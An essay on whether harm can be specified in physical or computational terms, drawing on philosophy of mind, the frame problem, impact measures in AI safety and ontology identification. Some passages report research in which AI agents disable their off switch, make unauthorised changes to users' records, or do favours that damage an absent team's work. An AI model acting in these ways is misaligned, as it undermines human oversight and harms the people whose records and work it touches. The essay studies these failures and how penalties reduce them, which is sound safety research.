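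Kim concluded that multiple realizability disqualifies psychological kinds from science. Fodor replied by asking why, in that case, there is anything except physics, a question Loewer (2009) took as a title. *Emergence Unscathed* also rejects Kim's conclusion. *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (Sober 1999) instead criticises the original argument. Reductionists often claim that physics can explain all the laws of the other sciences and every individual event those sciences explain. Sober disputes the common view that multiple realizability has refuted these claims.

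The outcome of this dispute matters little for specifying harm. A designer who wants a machine to avoid harm needs a condition that gives the right answer in each case, whether or not it appears in a law of nature. Kim's local reductions are more useful. In humans, dangerously low blood sugar is a glucose concentration below some threshold, a condition stated in chemical terms. Engineers can write many such conditions for particular bodies and particular dangers. But the conditions for low blood sugar, smoke inhalation and crushed fingers have nothing chemical or mechanical in common, so someone had to know that all three hurt people to list them together.

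Ned Block, another philosopher of mind, raised a similar challenge by asking Kim what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim answered that they share a pattern of typical causes and effects, and that defenders of functional definitions can offer nothing more. A local reductionist about harm could answer in the same way, but the shared pattern would be that each event leaves someone worse off, and describing it that way uses the high-level vocabulary again.

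### How common is multiple realization?

All of this assumes that the realizers really are different. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that genuine multiple realization is much rarer than most philosophers suppose. In their view, a difference between two realizers counts only if it affects how they do the job. In Shapiro's example, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not two realizations, because both metals have the rigidity that matters for pulling corks. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with a pair of wings are better candidates, since they work by different mechanisms.

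By this standard, many of the stock examples look weak. Two human brains differ in every cell, but that may be like the difference between steel and aluminium. Kim makes the related point that brain research goes on because neuroscientists expect members of a species to realise psychological states in much the same way. If they are right, it may be possible to describe human pain in fairly uniform neural terms, though octopus pain would need separate study.

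Shapiro also posed a dilemma. Two realizers that work in the same way are not really different, while two that work in different ways may have little in common except that they do the same job. Some narrow classes of harm fit the first case. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar whichever company made the pump, so the make of the pump matters no more than the metal of the corkscrew. Harm in general fits the second case. An insulin overdose starves the brain of glucose, while a false rumour changes what other people believe, and these mechanisms are different by any standard. Polger and Shapiro's doubts therefore make a physical definition of human pain more plausible but do little to support a physical definition of harm.

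### Why large numbers prove little

A small neural network shows why the number of physical forms harm can take is not a good guide to whether a low-level condition can cover them. This answers the simpler argument, which people sometimes make, that harm has too many forms for any such condition to cover.

Suppose a network has one output and one hidden layer of ten units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies the function tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The output is the sum of the ten units' results, each multiplied by one more weight. Swapping two units, along with their weights and constants, does not change this sum, so the ten units can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders that all give the same output.

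The signs can change too. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing every sign on the way into a unit reverses its result, and reversing the sign on the way out cancels this. For a unit with one input x,

3 × tanh(2x − 1) = −3 × tanh(−2x + 1)

Each of the ten units can be in either form, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The units can also be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so 3,628,800 × 1,024 = 3,715,891,200 settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, provided that no unit is idle and no two are copies or mirror images of each other.

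Defining this function by listing every setting would take about 3.7 billion clauses joined by "or", but a few lines of code can replace the list. The program flips the signs of any unit whose outgoing weight is negative, then sorts the units by outgoing weight, using their other weights to break ties. Two settings belong to the same family exactly when this procedure turns them into the same numbers. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that for networks of this kind without redundant units, no setting of the same size outside the family computes the same function, so the program covers every setting of that size that does.

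A property can have a short description even if it can be realised in infinitely many ways. Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's output unchanged. Infinitely many settings therefore compute the same function, but this one rule describes how to get from one to another. Temperature, which Putnam uses as an example of successful reduction, is similar. The molecules in a room at 20 degrees can move in a vast number of ways, but their average kinetic energy is the same in all of them.

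The physical forms of harm would have to be related in a comparable way. Some physical symmetries preserve harm. An overdose would be just as harmful if everything in the universe were a metre further to the left, or if two electrons in the patient's body had traded places. But these changes only produce a duplicate of the same overdose. Nobody knows of a physical operation that turns an overdose into a burglary and would also turn a harmless dose into a harmless visit. Overdoses and burglaries belong together because of what they do to people, whereas the network's settings are related by a fact about arithmetic that anyone can check without knowing what the network is for. This makes it doubtful that harm has a short physical description, but it is not a proof, and listing more forms of harm would not make it one.

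### Does moral content add a further obstacle?

Money is hard to define in physical terms, even though calling something money involves no moral judgement. Some philosophers think that evaluative words, which express a judgement that something is good or bad, are even harder to define. John McDowell argued that such words may be shapeless, meaning that the things they cover share no pattern that can be stated in non-evaluative words.

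McDowell was arguing against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, whom he took to be committed to the view that a value judgement has two separable parts, detecting a neutral feature of the world and having an attitude towards it. Roberts (2011) reconstructs his argument in *Shapelessness and the Thick*. If every evaluative word had a matching neutral feature, an outsider who did not share a community's values could learn to apply its evaluative words correctly by tracking those features alone. McDowell found this implausible. He suggested that the neutral feature may not exist, and that someone may need to understand the evaluative word to see why the things it applies to belong together.

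Supervenience does not rule this out, because it doesn't require cases with the same evaluation to resemble each other at the lower level.

Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples from other defenders of the idea. Margaret Little points out that people can be cruel by kicking a dog, mocking someone who is easily hurt or forgetting to invite someone to a party, whereas a spinal tap hurts but is not cruel. Simon Kirchin describes a child who desperately wants chocolate. Refusing to share it may be cruel, but refusing can be kind if the child's teeth are at risk, and sharing may be kinder after all if someone has just hurt the child's feelings. Kirchin thinks one could keep adding such details forever.

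Shapelessness is a stronger claim than multiple realizability. Roberts notes that animals may share no pattern in the facts that make them animals, yet they still share the non-evaluative property of being an animal. Similarly, pains in different species could lack a common chemistry but share a pattern of causes and effects. If harm is shapeless, harmful cases share no such pattern, even in the terms of biology, psychology or economics. Descriptions in terms of particles, bits or activations are non-evaluative too, so they couldn't express what the harmful cases have in common, and only a list like D would be left.

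### Is "harm" a thick concept?

Philosophers call words such as "good" and "wrong" thin, because they evaluate things without describing them much. Words such as "cruel", "tactful" and "courageous" are thick, because they seem to describe as well as evaluate. "Harm" has features of a thick word. Someone who says that a dose harmed a patient is reporting that the dose had some effect and judging that effect to be bad for the patient. But this isn't necessarily moral criticism. A person who injures an attacker in self-defence has harmed the attacker but may have acted rightly, whereas calling the same act cruel would normally condemn it.

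Some philosophers think that the descriptive and evaluative sides of a thick concept can be separated. On the simplest version that Roberts discusses, an act is tactful if and only if it has a certain non-evaluative feature T and is good because it has T. The counterfactual account of harm allows this kind of separation. In Richens and colleagues' formula, the probabilities describe what the action and its alternative would bring about, and the utility *U* measures how good the outcomes are. The default action can add a second evaluative element, such as a doctor's duty.

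Writing the formula this way moves the problem of shapelessness into *U* without solving it. Whether *U* has a non-evaluative pattern depends on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure and pain matter, *U* follows a psychological pattern, though that pattern may also be multiply realizable. If friendship, dignity or achievement also matter, it is much less clear that one could state the pattern without evaluative words.

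Roberts examines what philosophers must accept if they think thick concepts cannot be separated into parts. They must hold that thick concepts are shapeless, but this isn't enough to set them apart from their opponents, who can analyse "tactful" as partly thin evaluation and still allow that the features that make tactful acts good have no common pattern. Philosophers who reject separation must therefore add that calling an act tactful is an evaluation in its own right, not a way of calling it good. They must also accept holism, the view that a feature that makes one act tactful may make another tactless, and particularism, the view that no true and useful general principles determine which acts are tactful.

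The same 10 units from the insulin pump can save one patient and kill another, but this kind of dependence on context is not enough to establish holism about harm. Roberts points out that if a manageable set of principles captures how the context matters, we can add them to the description. Doctors do this with insulin when they adjust the dose for blood sugar, food and exercise. A defender of shapelessness has to claim that no such set of additions would ever be complete for harm as a whole. The defender can still accept rough rules, such as that large overdoses are usually harmful, as long as none matches the concept exactly.

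Roberts grants that nobody has a conclusive argument for or against shapelessness, and McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice. So shapelessness is a possibility that any proposed definition of harm must take into account, not an established barrier to defining harm.

### Can finite learners grasp a concept without a pattern?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that evaluative words do have a shape. Their essay *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) starts from how our moral judgements change as we learn more facts. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, then change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result.

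Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the rest of Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument. People learn a word from a limited number of examples and then apply it correctly to new cases, so they must have picked up something that the cases share, though it may be complicated. Wittgenstein observed that games seem to have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that if some games share one feature, others a second and others a third, then all games share the feature of having at least one of the three. They also argue that words apply to things because of how the things are, and that if right actions had no pattern that could be described in non-evaluative terms, it would be incredible that people managed to apply "right" to them so consistently.

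Tsu collects several replies. One is that a pattern people with finite minds can learn should be short and clear, yet nobody has produced a convincing one even for games. Another draws on Eleanor Rosch's psychological research, which suggests that people learn many concepts from typical examples rather than from a feature common to every member. That would explain why they recognise a robin as a bird faster than a penguin. A third is that learning a concept means learning rules with exceptions, such as that birds fly. McDowell's answer is that learners come to share a way of life, with its interests and its sense of which things are alike. Tsu gives the example of a grown man in China who dances in colourful clothes for his aged parents. A visitor could watch several such performances, notice everything they had in common and still not see why people call them acts of filial piety.

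These replies show that the argument does not establish the kind of simple pattern that would make a good definition. But they do not refute a weaker version of it. A person who learns to recognise harm has a finite brain, which sorts cases by a physical process. That process may rely on prototypes, exceptions and sympathy, but it takes in a limited amount of information and reaches a verdict. For any limited stock of described cases, some finite low-level procedure would therefore give the same verdicts as a particular person. The procedure might be as complicated as the brain itself, so this is no reason to expect a short rule. It does show that a finite machine can recognise a great deal of harm, because people do.

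That procedure would still not define harm. Väyrynen points out that people who fully understand a word can be wrong about what it covers. For centuries, doctors bled patients in the belief that this helped them. A procedure that perfectly copied those doctors' judgements would have classified bleeding patients as beneficial even when it harmed them. Learnability limits how complicated our judgements about harm can be, but harm itself may be more complicated.

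### Is shapelessness special to values?

Väyrynen accepts for the sake of argument that evaluative words may be shapeless but denies that this has much to do with values. The main evidence for shapelessness is what Kirchin calls outrunning. A person who lacks the concept of cruelty, given some examples of it described without the word "cruel", cannot reliably pick out further examples. Väyrynen replies that the same happens with many words that nobody considers evaluative. Philosophers have notoriously struggled to define even "horse" and "red" in independent terms. It seems impossible to specify which experiences are painful without relying on an understanding of "painful". Biologists classify structures in the body by the part they play in development, and a structure can keep its role even if some of the genes or molecules underneath it change.

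Outrunning requires only that no description without the word "cruel" matches cruelty exactly. Väyrynen argues that this could be true whether or not "cruel" is an evaluative word. At most, it would show that cruelty can't be reduced to something else, and the same may be true of many other concepts.

An opponent could answer that values are shapeless for two reasons, one general and one specific to values. Väyrynen replies that nobody has identified the second reason. This seems right as far as the published arguments go, and it makes the difficulty of defining harm much less mysterious, since "harm" may be hard to define in terms of bits for the same reason that "horse" is.

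Disagreements about harm can still be harder to settle than disagreements about what is a horse. People who disagree about whether an animal in a blurred photograph is a horse can go and look at it, or test its DNA. But people may agree on every medical fact about an operation that prolonged a painful life and still disagree about whether it harmed the patient. Someone who collects examples of harm has to decide whose judgement to record in such cases.

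### From definition to detection

The arguments from multiple realizability and shapelessness give good reason to doubt that anyone will write a short definition of harm in terms of particles or bits. They do not prove that none exists, or rule out low-level definitions of particular injuries in particular kinds of body. They also have very little bearing on detection, because a detector only has to do well on the cases it is used for, whereas a definition has to be right about every possible case. For example, a list of 50 substances that covers 98 of every 100 poisonings a hospital treats would be useful for detecting poisonings there, even though it fails as a definition of poison because it omits some poisons.

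Even McDowell's argument allows for a machine that detects harm. His outsider tries to learn an evaluative word from neutral features alone, without engaging with the values behind it. A machine that learns from examples labelled by people differs from this outsider because the labels already contain those people's evaluations. McDowell allowed that someone might coin a neutral term for the things an evaluative word covers, but suggested that people might be able to learn it only "parasitically", by first mastering the evaluative word. A classifier trained on human judgements of harm is parasitic in much the same way. It can work well even if harm is shapeless, as long as new cases resemble the old ones in ways that its training has captured.

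If all the harmful examples in a test are requests for poisons, a detector may catch every one, just as every recorded piece of jadeite in Kim's example was green. That success is no evidence that the detector would catch a plan to empty a pensioner's bank account, so someone has to test it on fraud as well.

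## Must a specification of harm list everything that could matter?

Nobody can test a detector on every kind of harm, so a designer might instead describe how the world works and let a machine calculate whom each action would hurt. The causal models of harm already depend on such a description. In the 1960s, AI researchers tried to write such descriptions in formal logic and found that they needed an enormous number of statements to describe even trivial actions.

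### What an action leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this difficulty in 1969, while trying to prove that someone who looks up a friend's number and dials it will get through. The proof failed because their axioms didn't rule out the caller losing the telephone while reading the phone book. They had to add a statement that people who have a telephone still have it after looking up a number. They called the problem of describing what actions change without listing everything they leave alone the frame problem.

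The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two actions, painting an object and moving it. The insulin pump works just as well. Suppose a description of the pump contains two statements:

- After the pump delivers *n* units, the reservoir holds *n* units fewer.
- After the user sets the time zone to *z*, the time zone is *z*.

The reservoir holds 200 units. The pump delivers 10 of them, and the user then changes the time zone from Boston's to Tokyo's. The two statements don't imply the obvious conclusion that 190 units are left, because neither rules out that changing the time zone empties the reservoir. The description also needs frame axioms, which state what each action does not change. Here, the axioms are that delivering insulin doesn't change the time zone and that setting the time zone doesn't change how much is in the reservoir.

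A description with *A* actions and *F* facts has *A* × *F* pairs of an action and a fact. Nearly every pair needs a frame axiom, a statement that the action leaves the fact unchanged. With 20 actions and 500 facts, there are 10,000 pairs. If each action changes three facts, 60 statements describe changes and the other 9,940 are frame axioms.

### Indirect effects and endless exceptions

Listing what an action does change is also hard, because many effects are indirect. This is the ramification problem. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard also moves the spoon resting in the cup. When a user fills the pump's tube, insulin flows to the end of it. If the tube is attached to the body, the insulin also enters the patient and lowers their blood sugar. If the patient is driving, the car may leave the road. A statement about filling tubes can't include all of these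 effects, so the usual remedy is to add general laws, such as that whatever leaves an attached tube enters the body, and derive the indirect effects from them. The machine will then find only the effects that follow from laws someone has written.

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to have its usual effect. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven ways a phone call could fail, including a page torn out of the phone book and a fault in the telephone system, and said they could think of as many more as they wished. Similarly, the rule that 10 units of insulin lower a patient's blood sugar fails if the tube is blocked, the insulin has spoiled in the heat, or the patient has just eaten a large bowl of rice. An engineer can add each of these exceptions to the rule, but the list has no natural end.

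### Assuming that everything else stays the same

People assume that things stay as they are unless they have a reason to think otherwise, rather than storing thousands of facts about what phone books leave unchanged. AI researchers call this assumption the common sense law of inertia, and much of the work on the frame problem went into expressing it precisely.

Classical logic can't express an assumption that holds only until contrary evidence arrives, because adding a premise to a classical argument never removes a conclusion. Such assumptions require a "non-monotonic" logic, in which new premises can cancel old conclusions. Early versions gave strange results. In the Yale shooting problem, which Lormand (1998) describes in *Frame Problem*, Fred is alive, someone loads a gun, and after a delay someone fires it at Fred. By default, living things stay alive and loaded guns stay loaded. If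 the gun stays loaded, Fred probably dies, which breaks the first default. But the logic equally allowed a story in which Fred survives because the gun somehow became unloaded during the delay. Some researchers resolved this by giving priority to defaults about earlier times. Others pointed out that the shot is a reason to expect Fred's death, while the story contains no reason to expect the gun to become unloaded.

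In 1991, Raymond Reiter found a solution within classical logic that uses one axiom for each fact instead of one for each pair of action and fact. For example, the tube is attached after an action if and only if the action attached it, or it was attached before and the action did not detach it. A description with 500 facts needs 500 such axioms, however many actions it covers. Given solutions like these, the encyclopedia describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

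As Lormand notes, a drawback of Reiter's method is that it assumes we know all the possible causes of each kind of effect. This is reasonable for a tube, which only a few actions can detach. The corresponding axiom for a patient would be that the patient is alive after an action if and only if the patient was alive before it and the action was not one that kills. To complete this axiom, someone would have to list every way of killing a person, which is the information a specification of harm was supposed to provide.

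### Deciding what is relevant

Philosophers took up the frame problem and gave it a wider meaning. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Daniel Dennett tells a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is working out how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. A third robot can label deductions as irrelevant, but it sits outside the room adding thousands of them to a list of things to ignore until its bomb explodes.

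Assuming that the walls keep their colour would save the second robot some work, but not enough. It would still have to consider real effects that have nothing to do with saving the battery, such as the turning of the wheels. Fodor compared the difficulty to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant does not solve this, because relevance depends on the task. Moving an empty cup may matter to a robot making tea because the cup is now within reach, and to a robot cleaning the cupboard because the shelf under the cup is now exposed. Fodor argued that no fact can be excluded in advance, since almost anything could turn out to bear on the consequences of an action.

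Lormand (1991), in *Framing the Frame Problem*, argues that this relevance problem only looks like the original frame problem. A computer whose sole job was to report as many effects of an event as it could would have no relevance problem, because every effect would be relevant to its job, but it would still need a way to infer that unaffected things stay the same. Unchanged facts can also be relevant. Dennett's robot, for example, has to take into account that the battery will stay on the wagon while the wagon moves.

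Lormand also proposes a remedy, in which the robots search backward from the goal as well as forward from the plan. Starting from the goal of saving the battery from the bomb, a robot finds rules about the distance between the two. It then works forward from its plan and considers only effects on their positions, so it never has to consider the wheels or the walls.

This is a convincing argument that the two problems are separate, so solving the technical one does not solve the other. But Lormand's remedy works because the goal already mentions the battery and the bomb. A robot whose goal was that nobody should end up worse off would have to work back from that goal to people's health, savings, friendships and reputations, and to everything that can affect them. If the goal were a pattern of bits, the search would be much narrower, but someone would first have to choose a pattern that corresponded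 to harm.

### Exceptions that only make sense at a higher level

Suppose an engineer writes a rule of the form "action X in state S is harmful". For the pump, the rule might be that delivering 10 units is harmful when the stored glucose reading is below 70, a common threshold for low blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre. The rule is sensible but has exceptions. The tube may lead into a test bottle, or the reading may come from a simulator in a training class. The sensor may also have come loose and be giving a low reading while the patient's blood sugar is dangerously high.

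An engineer who knows about an exception can often turn it into a low-level condition, for instance by adding a bit that is 1 in training mode. But these exceptions belong together only because in each case the dose leaves nobody with too little blood sugar, just as substances belong on a list of poisons only because of what they do to people. An engineer who saw only the bits would have no reason to add another exception.

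Default reasoning helps a machine use such a rule without first checking every exception. The machine can treat the dose as harmful unless it has information to the contrary. But a rule that holds "normally" is incomplete as a definition until someone specifies which cases are abnormal. The frame problem makes it hard to know when a list of those cases is complete, though it doesn't prove that a complete list is impossible.

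### Penalising change instead of naming harm

Some AI researchers have tried to avoid listing everything that could matter. An agent told to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase because nobody told it not to. Instead of listing vases and everything else of value, a designer can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it changes the world more than the task requires. Researchers call such penalties impact measures, or side-effect penalties.

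The most literal low-level specification of harm would add up how far every particle ends up from where it would otherwise have been. In *Worrying about the Vase*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner (writing as TurnTrout) rejects this measure as hopeless, because random events throughout the universe would dominate it and it would penalise an agent as much for saving a vase as for breaking one.

Fodor noticed a problem with counting changed facts instead of moved particles. If we call every particle a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is on, then turning off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Nobody would call this a large side effect, because nobody cares about fridgeons, but a count of changes leaves out what people care about.

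Turner's own proposal was whitelisting. The agent sorts what it sees into kinds of object, such as vases, boxes and people, and receives a penalty for turning one kind into another unless that change is on a list of permitted ones. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds (simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares), an agent with a whitelist reached every goal without side effects, while an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. The designer has to supply the list of permitted changes and a suitable set of kinds, but not a list of harms. Turner admits that the method would not penalise passing a powerful magnet over someone's hard drive, because the object would still be a hard drive after its data was erased.

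### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure side effects by the options that an action closes off. Let *R*(*s*; *x*) be the reachability of state *x* from state *s*. It is 1 if the agent is already in *x*, a smaller number the longer the agent would need to get there, and 0 if it never could. If *s* is the current state and *s′* the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing, the penalty is

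d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max{0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x)}

where the sum runs over all |S| states *x* in the world. The formula averages the losses of reachability and ignores the gains. The agent then maximises its task reward minus β times this penalty, where the designer chooses β.

In one grid world, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right. The agent can push it back from there but ends up on the other side of it, so neither route lets the agent restore the starting position exactly. A simpler penalty, which measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline state, is therefore equally large for both routes, and an agent trained with it pushed the box into the corner. The relative reachability penalty is larger for the corner because pushing the box there makes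 every state with the box elsewhere unreachable. The agent trained with this penalty took the longer route.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its real task, and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them. It uses Q-values. As the podcast AXRP (2021) explains in an interview with Turner, a Q-value measures how well an agent can achieve a goal if it takes a given action in a given state. Write *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) for the Q-value of auxiliary goal *i*, and ∅ for doing nothing. Then

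Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

New reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where *R* is the reward for the real task and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The method also kept the box out of the corner in a version of the same puzzle. Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals did not have to be about boxes. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough. Their explanation is that very different goals tend to depend on the same things, so an action that ruins one often ruins many others, including the goal that the designers really had in mind but failed to state.

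Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals, to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. Disabling the switch makes the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a measure that ignores gains does not discourage this. In tests, the agent with relative reachability disabled the switch, while the agent with attainable utility preservation left it alone, provided that it compared outcomes several steps ahead.

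But too much caution makes the agent useless. Reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing was therefore as large as the scale, which made the reward 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

### Equal changes, unequal harms

The main objection to impact measures is that a harmless change can be as large as a harmful one. Relative reachability gives an example in a world where the only facts are whether a disposable syringe has been used and whether a patient is alive. This world has four states, and at first the agent can reach all of them. Reachability is 1 if a state can ever be reached and 0 otherwise. Using the syringe puts the two states with an unused syringe out of reach, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If the patient dies instead, the two states with a living patient are out of reach, and the penalty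 is again 0.5.

Attainable utility preservation can even give the worse action a smaller penalty. Suppose the only auxiliary goal has a Q-value of 10 if the patient lives and 6 if the patient dies. For a dose that kills a patient who would have lived, the scaled penalty is |6 − 10| / 10 = 0.4. For a dose that saves a patient who would have died, it is |10 − 6| / 6, or about 0.67. Turner and colleagues also allow designers to divide by the penalty of some mild action instead, which makes the two penalties equal if the divisor is the same. Relative reachability does better here because it ignores gains and so does not penalise the rescue, but ignoring gains also led the agent to disable its off switch.

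Defenders of the penalty can reply that the method also relies on the task reward. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. Krakovna and colleagues use the task reward to separate the two cases. The reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty for the eggs, while the small gain from a shortcut through the vase is not enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking it. By the same reasoning, a large enough reward for keeping patients alive would outweigh the penalty for the rescue. This is a good reply if the aim is enforcement, since the penalty discourages damage that nobody thought to mention. But the designer still has to decide beforehand how much the omelette and the patient are worth, so the size of a change doesn't define harm.

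Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state a weight, possibly learned from human feedback. With suitable weights, the patient's death would have a much larger penalty than the used syringe. The weights would then contain a judgement about how much each state matters, which the original measure did not include.

A low-level vocabulary makes the problem harder. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues consider feasible only in grid worlds. Even a 300-bit memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. Turner points out that entropy may prevent the universe from ever returning to exactly the same configuration of particles, so even a harmless action can make exact configurations permanently unreachable. To make the measure useful, someone has to group configurations that count as the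 same for practical purposes, such as all those in which the vase is intact.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Researchers have since applied these ideas to AI agents built on language models, which send emails, edit files and change records. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), work on such agents has mostly tested for side effects instead of training against them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation by replacing the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models. It also adjusts the strength of the penalty as mistakes occur, whereas older methods typically kept it fixed.

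*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorised, and a program counted every other change as collateral damage. For example, if a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, cancelling the whole series counts as damage. The models achieved the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs, which suggests that they can usually pick out what is relevant to an everyday task without written rules of relevance. But they made an unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent of runs. The rate was about 21 or 22 per cent when the records were linked or spread across several tools, and 9 per cent when the target stood alone, which is consistent with indirect effects being hard to track.

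This test is a whitelist of changes to records, and each task needed its own list. *Task Success Is Not Enough* states that the test measures lack of authorisation, not realised harm. The test counts an unauthorised but helpful comment on a ticket as damage, but not an authorised email that ruins someone's reputation.

Penalties can also reduce the harm these agents do. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another that could damage the work of an absent team. Penalising the damaging favours reduced the share of favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. The researchers had to identify in advance whose work could be harmed, which relative reachability does not require.

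*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to price the risks of AI agents. It compares each action with doing nothing, but only for the parts of the world that a contract designates, such as financial ledgers, databases, legal commitments and security permissions. Generating text does not count as an action to be priced. If an agent typed dangerous medical advice to its user, and the contract did not mention the user's health, the advice would not count as having side effects.

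## What happens when the low-level description itself changes?

A whitelist, a penalty or a contract refers to entries in some description of the world, and that description can change. Suppose a software update makes an insulin pump store glucose in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. A reading of 70 becomes 3.9, and even a dangerously high reading is about 20. A rule that treats a dose as harmful when the stored number is below 70 now treats every dose as harmful, although insulin's effect on patients hasn't changed.

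An engineer could fix this quickly, because the old number is always about 18 times the new one. The problem is much harder when a machine learns its own model of the world and later replaces it with a better one. AI researchers call the kinds of object and property in such a model the machine's ontology. If a definition of harm mentions objects in the old ontology, something has to determine what it refers to in the new one. Low-level definitions are especially vulnerable to this problem, because physics has replaced its basic objects more than once since 1900, while "the patient died" has meant much the same thing throughout.

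### The diamond maximizer

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) set the problem of describing a program that, given vast computing power, would turn as much matter as possible into diamond. This looks like the easiest possible case for a low-level goal. The program's score is the total time that carbon atoms spend covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is defined by a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The definition mentions no people or purposes, so if the problem is still hard, the complexity of human values can't be the only reason it is hard to give machines goals.

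Even this definition took two attempts. A reader's comment quotes a version that gives each carbon atom three neighbours and asks whether it should be four. Carbon atoms have three neighbours in graphite, so a machine that followed that version would have made graphite.

Before the machine can count carbon atoms, it has to find them in its model of the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the standard theoretical example of a powerful agent, considers every computable environment it might be in. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts the agent's sensor readings. The designers know what the program's output means, because it has to match the signal from, say, a camera, but they don't know what the numbers inside the program represent.

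A weight bouncing on a spring shows why this matters. One program stores the weight's position and velocity and updates both at every step. Another stores only the last two positions and calculates the next one as

next = c × latest − previous

where *c* is a constant that depends on the spring and on the time between readings. For an ideal spring, both programs make the same correct predictions forever. Suppose the goal is to keep the weight slow, and someone writes it as "keep the second stored number near zero". In the first program that number is the velocity, but in the second it is an old position. The velocity can be worked out from the second program's numbers, but only by someone who understands how the program works. AIXI's hypotheses include programs of every length and design, and nobody has a general rule for finding the diamonds in all of them.

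The designers could instead define the goal in terms of the camera's signal, whose meaning they do know. The machine could then succeed by holding a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera.

Suppose they avoid the problem by writing the machine's model themselves. The model represents the world as a list of atoms, each with a code for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. A short program can now measure the diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Within this model, that test works as a low-level predicate.

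But atoms consist of nuclei and electrons, which physicists now describe in terms of quantum fields. When the machine adopts a quantum field model, the model has no entries with code 6. The count is then zero whatever the machine does, so the machine has no reason to prefer one action to another.

If the designers allow only atomic models, the simplest explanation of a quantum experiment may be that a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's sensors. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, describes this as one probable reaction. The agent would treat subatomic particles as an illusion and try to make diamonds in other possible worlds.

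A chemist would redefine carbon as whatever has six protons. This is common sense, but nobody has turned it into a procedure a machine could apply to any new theory. Yudkowsky's definition already uses protons, so it would still work after the discovery of the nucleus, but later discoveries could undermine it. The essay leaves the reader to define exactly what "bound" means in a quantum system.

### Why harm is harder than diamond

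People can at least check a new definition of diamond against the old one by confirming that it covers stones everyone agrees are diamonds. Some borderline cases remain, such as carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and slowly decays into nitrogen. Yudkowsky's definition counts it as carbon. Someone writing in 1900 could not have considered the question, because nobody knew about neutrons, but little would depend on the answer.

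Borderline cases of harm matter a great deal. If a new model describes people as brains with certain parts and abilities, someone has to decide whether a chimpanzee, which has some of them, counts as a person. We can use neuroscience to list what the chimpanzee has, but not to determine how much is enough to make it a person. Pärnpuu gives a similar example, a medical system that defines human beings as purely biological organisms. If people began to replace parts of their bodies with technology, a patient with artificial limbs and a brain chip might come to harm in surgery because the system no longer classified them as human.

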